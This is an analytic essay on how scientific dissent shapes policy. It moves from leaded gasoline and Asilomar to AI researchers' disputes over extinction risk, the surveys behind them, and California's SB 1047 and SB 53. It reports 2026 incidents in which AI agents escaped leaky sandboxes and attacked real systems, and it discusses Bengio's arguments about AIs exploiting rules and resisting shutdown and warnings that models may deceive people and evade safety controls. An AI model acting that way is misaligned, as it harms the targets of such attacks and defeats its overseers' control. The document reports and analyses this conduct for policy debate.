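Their example is bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts somewhat like oestrogen. About 90 percent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, and no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Toxicologists had an explicit standard against choosing such insensitive animals, although every experiment involves some choice between risking false alarms and risking missed dangers.

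Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who criticize judging dissent by motive, think these criteria fail too. As Miller explains their objections, people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt the safety of childhood vaccines, work against the interests of drug companies, so the conditions about producers miss two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. This makes Biddle and Leuschner's list less useful but does not refute them, since they never claimed to cover every case. The two sides in a dispute also often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one side sees a signal where the other sees noise.

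This happened with Mann's graph of past temperatures. Biddle and Leuschner say that its critics Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, who later co-wrote the 2025 climate review with four others, discarded a real pattern as noise in a 2005 paper. A later analysis supported Mann, but a politician such as Barton could hardly have checked the criticism in 2005.

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "misguided and dangerous" to treat dissent as the obstacle to good policy. In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, they propose giving the public good reasons to trust scientists, so that bad dissent does less damage. Furman retells their main example in a review that shares the title of their book, *The Fight against Doubt*. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to dissenters for advice, and about 330,000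 people died unnecessarily. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also want governments to argue openly about values, since more data will not persuade someone who objects to a policy for moral reasons.

Furman agrees with much of this but doubts that the public can spot the value judgments in technical work. For example, the choice of comparison drivers in the 1926 study of leaded gasoline looked purely technical but made harm to a whole town very hard to detect.

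### Kehoe and Watson

Kehoe easily meets three of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. Being wrong about lead had severe consequences, he protected the companies from the risk of a false alarm, and most of the people who breathed the exhaust had no share in the profits. The condition about scientific standards is harder to apply. His 1925 animal experiments plainly fell short of those standards, but Edsall dismissed his evidence immediately. The 1928 study was much more careful. Kehoe's great mistake was to treat typical lead levels as natural, and few people knew enough to challenge him until Patterson did in 1965. The criteria would therefore have counted against Kehoe when he had little influence, but would have been inconclusive when he had a great deal.

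Biddle and Leuschner's criteria give much the same result for Watson. If he had been wrong in 1975, there might have been an epidemic. He put biologists' freedom to work ahead of that risk, and most of the people exposed to it were not biologists. He presented no research, so he broke no research standard. The criteria therefore can't distinguish Watson from Kehoe in his prime, although Kehoe was wrong and Watson's doubts about the hazard proved sound. Biddle and Leuschner could fairly reply that they are trying to identify dissent that obstructs research, not dissent that is false, and that Watson wanted the experiments to go ahead. But an official deciding on a precaution mostly needs to know whether the danger is real.

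Miller tries to repair the criteria with three new conditions. Under these, dissent is inappropriate if it came from a politically illegitimate process, would spread the risks unfairly, or uses standards of evidence that make some results almost impossible to reach. Miller's example of the last is an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybugs. Nearly all of them died after eight days, so the researcher stopped the next experiment after seven and declared the corn safe. The evidence condition applies better to Kehoe, who demanded proof of harm while his own laboratory did most of the research into it. However, Watson's dissent could easily be inappropriate under the fairness condition as well.

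De Melo-Martín and Intemann's account fits Kehoe and Watson better, provided the emphasis is on warranted trust. Officials already trusted Kehoe, and trusting him more would have made things worse. But De Melo-Martín and Intemann also propose reducing commercial influence on research. In 1926 that would have meant paying for the follow-up studies with public money, as the government's committee had asked, and it would not have required silencing Kehoe or judging his sincerity. Watson's dissent needed no special treatment either. The organisers at Asilomar heard him out, the participants outvoted him, and the NIH relaxed the rules as the evidence came in.

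The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, points out that trust takes years to build, while officials have to decide now which dissenters to listen to. Elliott thinks criteria like Miller's can identify flagrant cases, and suggests handling the harder ones by bringing the disputed value judgements into the open. Disclosing funding would also help a little. Hayhurst's editorial would have carried less weight if readers had known that Ethyl was paying him.

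Other proposals would give dissent an official place. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses having expert committees publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court judges publish dissenting opinions. Andrew Lewis wrote a minority report at Asilomar, and his panel adopted its main demand a day later. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* favours reviving Arthur Kantrowitz's plan for a "science court", in which rival experts would cross-examine each other in public before a panel of scientists. The panel would then advise Congress and the president. On the evidence available in 1925, a science court would probably have found the danger from leaded exhaust unproven, and politicians would still have had to decide whether to let sales continue in the meantime.

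## What prominent AI researchers disagree about

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now think people could lose control of AI, with catastrophic results, and that this possibility justifies restraint before anyone has proved it. LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

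Researchers' guesses at the probability of such a catastrophe vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0 percent for LeCun, about 50 percent for Hinton and for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 percent, but that he usually told people 10 to 20 percent to take account of colleagues who thought the danger was smaller.

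### The main positions

Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* starts from the fact that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people would behave as its developers intend. He thinks AI may come to match human experts at almost any mental task, including AI research. A company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of such a system as researchers, and they might produce far more capable successors within months. If a successor had a goal that required it to keep running, people who could switch it off would be an obstacle. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that this won't happen, though he doesn't claim that it will. Like Sydney Brenner at Asilomar, he puts the burden of proof on the optimists.

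Hinton argues that computers have an advantage over brains because engineers can run many copies of a program and combine what they learn. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, rejects this. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He calls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a science-fiction term. LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build limits into the systems that do.

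In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to adopt. They expect people to keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits and monitoring. They favour resilience (preparing society to absorb and repair harm) over limits on who may build AI.

Timnit Gebru, who studies the social effects of AI, thinks talk of extinction distracts from harm that companies are already doing. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a pause in AI development, she and three colleagues replied that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power.

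In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023, he said some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt open-source competitors. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who led the team that built an image collection that helped start the deep learning boom, is more moderate. She argued in early 2025 that AI policy should be based on science rather than science fiction. Both made these remarks before the incidents of 2026.

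Some researchers have become more worried. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

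### What the surveys found

Surveys of less famous researchers seem to contradict one another. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found that only about 3 percent worry most about extinction, a result *Nature* reported in April 2026. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), the median estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), looked for the reasons behind the disagreement.

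| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues, October 2023; 15 percent response | Probability that AI will wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5 percent |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, June–July 2024; 7.6 percent response | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Existential risk 3.4 percent; malicious use, the commonest answer, 10.6 percent |
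| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and students; 10 percent response | Agreement with nine statements | 77 percent: technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43 percent: such risks are generally overstated |

The results are compatible because the questions differ. Suppose 100 researchers each think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and a 90 percent chance of filling the internet with misinformation. If a survey asked only for their main worry, all 100 might name misinformation, and the survey would record no concern about extinction. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own sample. 86 percent of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger, yet 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

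O'Donovan and colleagues counted some closely related worries separately. Another 4 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what people want, and 1 percent concerned human disempowerment. No single worry dominated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar spread. Each expert could choose three worries, but only 27 percent chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

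O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". Their survey shows that extinction isn't what most researchers think about first, but it doesn't show how likely they consider it. A government might reasonably act on a 5 percent chance of extinction even if no researcher ranked it first.

The probability estimates also have problems. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for AI advances in general, although losing control is only one way those advances could cause a catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part, complained to Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey did not specify a mechanism for extinction.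 Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate her method because of misunderstandings. At least her respondents weren't mostly activists, since only about a tenth said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard answered nearly the same question, and the median answer was around 50 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started their survey in their response rate, but they analysed answers from only about 4 percent of the people they invited.

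Both large surveys are also old by the standards of this field. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in a new survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Opinion has probably moved towards restraint, but different samples and wording could account for some of the change.

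### How capable, and how soon

Estimates of the danger depend heavily on how capable people expect AI to become. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if it could by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

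Two researchers who disagree only about the speed of progress could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of five. But 10 percent is far from Yudkowsky's estimate, so most of that gap must come from other beliefs, such as what a very capable AI would do.

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. Bengio admits that before ChatGPT, he and most other researchers thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved several such problems. In the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw a 50 percent chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a skilled person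 eight hours. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks of that length.

This record is evidence against confidently dismissing superintelligence as science fiction. It doesn't show that superintelligence is close, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and programming and still lack abilities it would need to take control of anything.

### Whether AI will have aims of its own

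Field found that respondents tended to hold one of two views of AI. Some saw it as a controllable tool, like other software, and tended to think people could simply turn it off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. About half of all respondents expected such drives to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Respondents who worried least also knew least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find certain steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Field infers that better explanations would reduce scepticism.

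Worry about AI could lead people to read about safety, rather than the reading making them worried. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Unfamiliarity with these arguments can't explain LeCun's view, because he has debated them with Bengio many times.

Bengio argues that an AI could do serious damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given, even if it develops no strange desires. Suppose its developers give it a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach within any reasonable reading of the rules, nothing goes wrong. If it is hard, the system searches for ways to reach it anyway, and a powerful search is likely to find readings of the rules that fit their wording but not their purpose, as company lawyers do with tax codes.

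### Whether people can fix faults after release

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to find most faults through small failures and correct them, as happened with earlier technologies. Bengio doubts that humanity would get many chances to correct a system that could outwit its makers. Developers choose how such a system learns rather than writing its behaviour directly, so they may not find a fault even when they look for it.

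Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Smaller disasters may provide a warning, since the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Lovelock and DuPont also relied on early warning when they argued for waiting to regulate CFCs, but the ozone damage over Antarctica happened too fast to provide it.

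How companies release their models also matters, because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers but can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Who would control AI

Ng and LeCun defend open models partly because they fear strict rules would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor share this fear and add that depending on a few suppliers would make the world more fragile. Bengio also worries about concentrated power, but he thinks unregulated AI could let one company or government dominate everyone else.

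Better measurements of AI's abilities would not settle this disagreement. Someone who thinks loss of control is quite likely could still oppose a licensing law because it gives the state too much power, while someone who thinks extinction is impossible could support it to restrain the companies.

### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent run of such incidents. The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments for testing, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said the incidents were "totally preventable" and the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". Jordan also blamed bad engineering, saying that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could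 get.

Anthropic had disclosed four similar incidents with its own models by early September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), partly supports LeCun's reading. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so they attacked real systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

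LeCun and Anthropic largely agree about how such agents got out, but disagree about whether a well-designed agent should have stopped once it had reason to think the target was real. A human security tester who noticed that a practice target was a real company and carried on would probably be fired, even if the employer had made the original mistake.

Researchers could help decide between the two readings by putting the same models in a properly sealed environment and varying how clearly the evidence indicates that the target is real. If the models reliably stop when the evidence is clear, the sandbox caused most of the problem, but if they often continue, the fault is in the models and better sandboxes will only hide it.

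The incidents are weak evidence that AI has aims of its own, since the models were pursuing assigned tasks. They are stronger evidence for Bengio's point about goals and rules. LeCun's explanation is less reassuring than he suggests. He thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Jordan expects more episodes. If the leading companies can't reliably contain today's agents, there is reason to doubt they will contain more capable ones.

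### Money, motives and Baum's warning

Seth Baum, who directs an institute that studies catastrophic risks, warned in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that companies might use doubt about AI risk as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used doubt about the harms of their products. He thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest. But companies could profit from avoiding regulation, and a campaign would be easy to run because the subject was uncertain and many people were sincerely sceptical. A company could publicise the doubts of respected scientists instead of inventing its own, much as the propagandist does in Weatherall and colleagues' model. Field makes a similar comparison with climate scepticism, which he says delayed policy.

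Part of the industry now behaves as Baum predicted. In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by selling AI chips, and a slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

The heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among those giving the warnings, which Baum did not foresee. Their critics say the companies benefit from fear. Huang suspects "ulterior reasons" and thinks they want relief from existing laws. Jordan calls their requests for regulation "theater" and says that a company preparing to sell shares could use saving humanity as an excuse for missing its targets. But LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Jordan and LeCun contradict each other about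 whether fear benefits the companies, and neither offers figures. Even if the warnings are profitable, they could also be sincere.

The researchers have stakes too. LeCun used to be chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models, and he has since founded a start-up, AMI Labs. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company is building "world models" for industry, an alternative to the language models that LeCun considers a dead end. His company would benefit if investors came to share his doubts about language models, but he held those doubts long before he founded it.

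Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop safer AI, and its donors include people and foundations that take catastrophic risk seriously. Two such funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for Grace and colleagues' survey. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much money and effort into AI risk. O'Donovan and colleagues aren't neutral either, as they begin their paper by criticising AI safety research for favouring speculative dangers over immediate ones.

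In the dispute over leaded gasoline, nearly all the money was on one side, so an official who discounted paid experts would have listened more to the people who turned out to be right. That rule is much less useful for AI. Applied strictly, it would exclude LeCun, Bengio and most people who have worked on frontier models, because companies employ them.

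## What the disagreement has done to AI laws and company commitments

In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, while LeCun and Fei-Fei Li criticised it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li to help lead an expert group. A year after the veto, he signed a weaker law that drew on the group's advice.

The tracing test works fairly well for California, where the bills, committee papers and veto message are public. It is harder to apply to the open letters researchers have signed, the slowdown company heads debated in September 2026, and recent federal and international action, because the people who made those decisions gave few or no reasons.

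### California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth that many operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It would have banned the release of any model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year.

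The bill would have split the burden of proof between developers, who had to test their models and keep the results, and the state's Attorney General, who had to convince a court that a developer had broken the law.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) recounts that Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risks. Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that it was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Fortune also reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists her and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the critics. Several trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed the bill.

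Some of the objections changed the bill before it passed. Open-source developers worried that the shutdown rule would make them responsible for copies other people had downloaded, so the Assembly committee limited the rule to copies the developer controlled. The Chamber of Commerce complained that to get the exemption for harmless models, developers had to show that a model was harmless before training it. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, which left more models under the rules.

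### The veto

The Legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored how people used a model, he argued, so it would apply strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

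Newsom's message mentions no researcher. In it, he rejected the strongest form of dissent, disagreeing with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Like George W. Bush's doubts about climate science, Newsom's objection about model size was evidently not the deciding factor. If small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is a broader law. Yet the law Newsom signed a year later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. On the blog thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also found it hard to reconcile Newsom's call for safety protocols with his veto of a bill that mainly required them.

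The best evidence that Li influenced Newsom is *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), from the Office of the Governor of California, which announced both the veto and her new role. In it, Li says that governing AI must "depend upon scientific evidence", and in his message Newsom demands a law based on "empirical evidence and science". But almost anyone could endorse those phrases, including the bill's supporters. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

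Newsom almost certainly knew that Li opposed the bill, since she had done so in public and he was about to give her a job. He may plausibly have relied on her view, but no document shows it. He also had an obvious economic reason for the veto. Near the top of his veto message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Google thanked him afterwards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He would probably have vetoed the bill even without Li's opposition, but he would have found it harder to present the veto as a defence of science, because Hinton and Bengio supported the bill.

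### Li's expert group and SB 53

Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. The group published its findings in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

In passages of the report that legislators later quoted, Bommasani and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around safety controls. They compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer, and argued that AI developers should have to disclose what they know about their models' risks. They also recommended assessments by outsiders and a system for reporting accidents.

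Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned part of this advice into law. It differs from SB 1047 in most of the ways that matter to a company:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **Safety plan** | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Developer chooses its own plan, publishes it and must follow it |
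| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| **Largest fine** | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
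| **Oversight** | New nine-member board | Yearly advice from an existing department on whom the law should cover |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties.

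Legislators made some of these cuts late and against the experts' advice. In the summer of 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection followed the group's recommendation and added a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators had removed it by September. According to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and the opponents it lists are all business groups. The same round of changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The industry was not united, since Anthropic supported the bill, but business groups clearly had more effect here than the researchers the governor had chosen.

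Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm generally counts only if it comes from a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed these break-ins, though SB 53 probably did not require them to. SB 1047 arguably would have required them to report some of the break-ins.

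The committee's September analysis is a rare official document that discusses expert disagreement directly. It describes the extent of the risk from rogue or deceptive AI as "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts", partly because there is still little evidence. The committee did not treat this as a reason to do nothing. A law requiring companies to publish what they know is a sensible response to a dispute caused by missing evidence, and both sides can accept it more easily than a ban.

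In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes say that the law moves towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Newsom had given Li, a prominent opponent of the earlier bill, a part in designing the next one, and she then defended it in public. Paul Berg did something similar in 1974, when he invited Stanley Cohen to sign the letter on recombinant DNA rather than write a rival one.

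California blocked SB 1047 and adopted a much narrower law a year later. Li's opposition probably contributed to both results, but business opposition better explains the final cuts.

### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Russell and other researchers signed it, as did Elon Musk.

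The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Gebru and others criticised it publicly, but their criticism probably wasn't the reason. The letter asked for a halt that included "all key actors", and nobody had the power to impose one. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the AI companies could not expect a decision within months, and each could expect to fall behind if it stopped alone.

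Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no rule, which made it easy to sign and left opponents nothing specific to block. The committee papers for both California bills later cited it among the reasons for concern.

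The third statement, from October 2025, is the most interesting for the burden of proof. More than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for a ban on superintelligence, according to The Decoder. The ban would last until the public strongly supported the technology and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and control it.

Under this wording, disagreement among experts keeps the ban in place. If "broad" means nine researchers in ten, 11 doubters out of 100 could prolong the ban even if the other 89 became convinced that superintelligence was safe. The Kehoe rule had the opposite effect, because leaded gasoline stayed on sale while there were doubts, and companies gained from leaving questions unresolved. Under this ban, a company would have to resolve the questions before it could proceed. Surveys of AI researchers suggest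 that the condition is far from met.

Russell said the signers did not want "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only adequate safety measures. Most safety rules name someone to decide when a product has passed, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how broad it must be. Without a judge, a small group of sincere pessimists could delay a safe technology indefinitely, as could a company that paid people to raise doubts about a rival's system. A ban might also make it harder to gather the evidence needed to lift it, although researchers could still study weaker systems.

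These are real drawbacks, but the signers can reply that people may not get a second chance if the first superintelligence is unsafe. LeCun's own view also implies that a ban on superintelligence would do little harm to the companies that make language models, because he thinks those models are a dead end.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

The debate about slowing down became more practical after that summer's break-ins. In early September two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that the threat to humanity was getting too little attention. A few days later, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

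Amodei wanted the leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted regulation, and coordination among companies with help from the United States and other democracies. He wanted these countries to work with authoritarian governments too, but admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) calls his plan the most detailed that any of the company heads had offered.

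Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should coordinate and thought they should start before any law required it. He spoke of "pacing", meaning progress that would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". This promise is almost impossible to check because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it could otherwise go. Earlier that month, the company had published a policy statement supporting mandatory national safety requirements and international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

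Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. LeCun was not worried about the incidents that prompted the proposal, and a year earlier he had called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn about AI while building it. But LeCun no longer worked for Meta, which had its own reasons to refuse because it was trying to catch up with its rivals. Beijing also objected to what an ABC7 headline called Amodei's "call to curb China's AI development".

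On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts a business group consulted that autumn opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

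Even if the suit fails, it has given companies' lawyers a reason to advise them against talking to one another. Companies normally use such talks to assure one another that they will hold back. In the example of ten parties, even a party that fears the danger holds back only if it is fairly sure that the others will too.

The firmest result so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access. This could be valuable because outsiders would learn about dangerous behaviour sooner. But the commitment does not require either company to stop if the evaluators find something bad, and it does not bind Meta.

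Researchers' dissent explains little of this outcome. Amodei and Altman knew that many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, yet they called for a slowdown. The plan depends on rivals and governments that had commercial or strategic reasons to refuse and would probably have refused even if LeCun had agreed with Hinton.

### Washington

The US government restricted AI models in 2026 without waiting for experts to agree. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's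 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

The tracing test cannot be applied here because the necessary documents are not available. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials may have consulted sceptical researchers, worried ones or neither. The episode shows that an agency can act quickly when it already has the legal power and needs nobody else's agreement, as the National Institutes of Health did after Asilomar.

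The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The researchers' dispute about extinction has little bearing on any of these issues.

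That dispute could carry more weight under a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. If such a standard became law, a company could bring a respected sceptic to testify, and the government would have to overcome that testimony with evidence about an event that had not happened. The EPA avoided this problem in 1976 because the *Ethyl* judges let it act on suspected risks.

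### The Paris Call and the International AI Safety Report

International promises have been easier to get when they require less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

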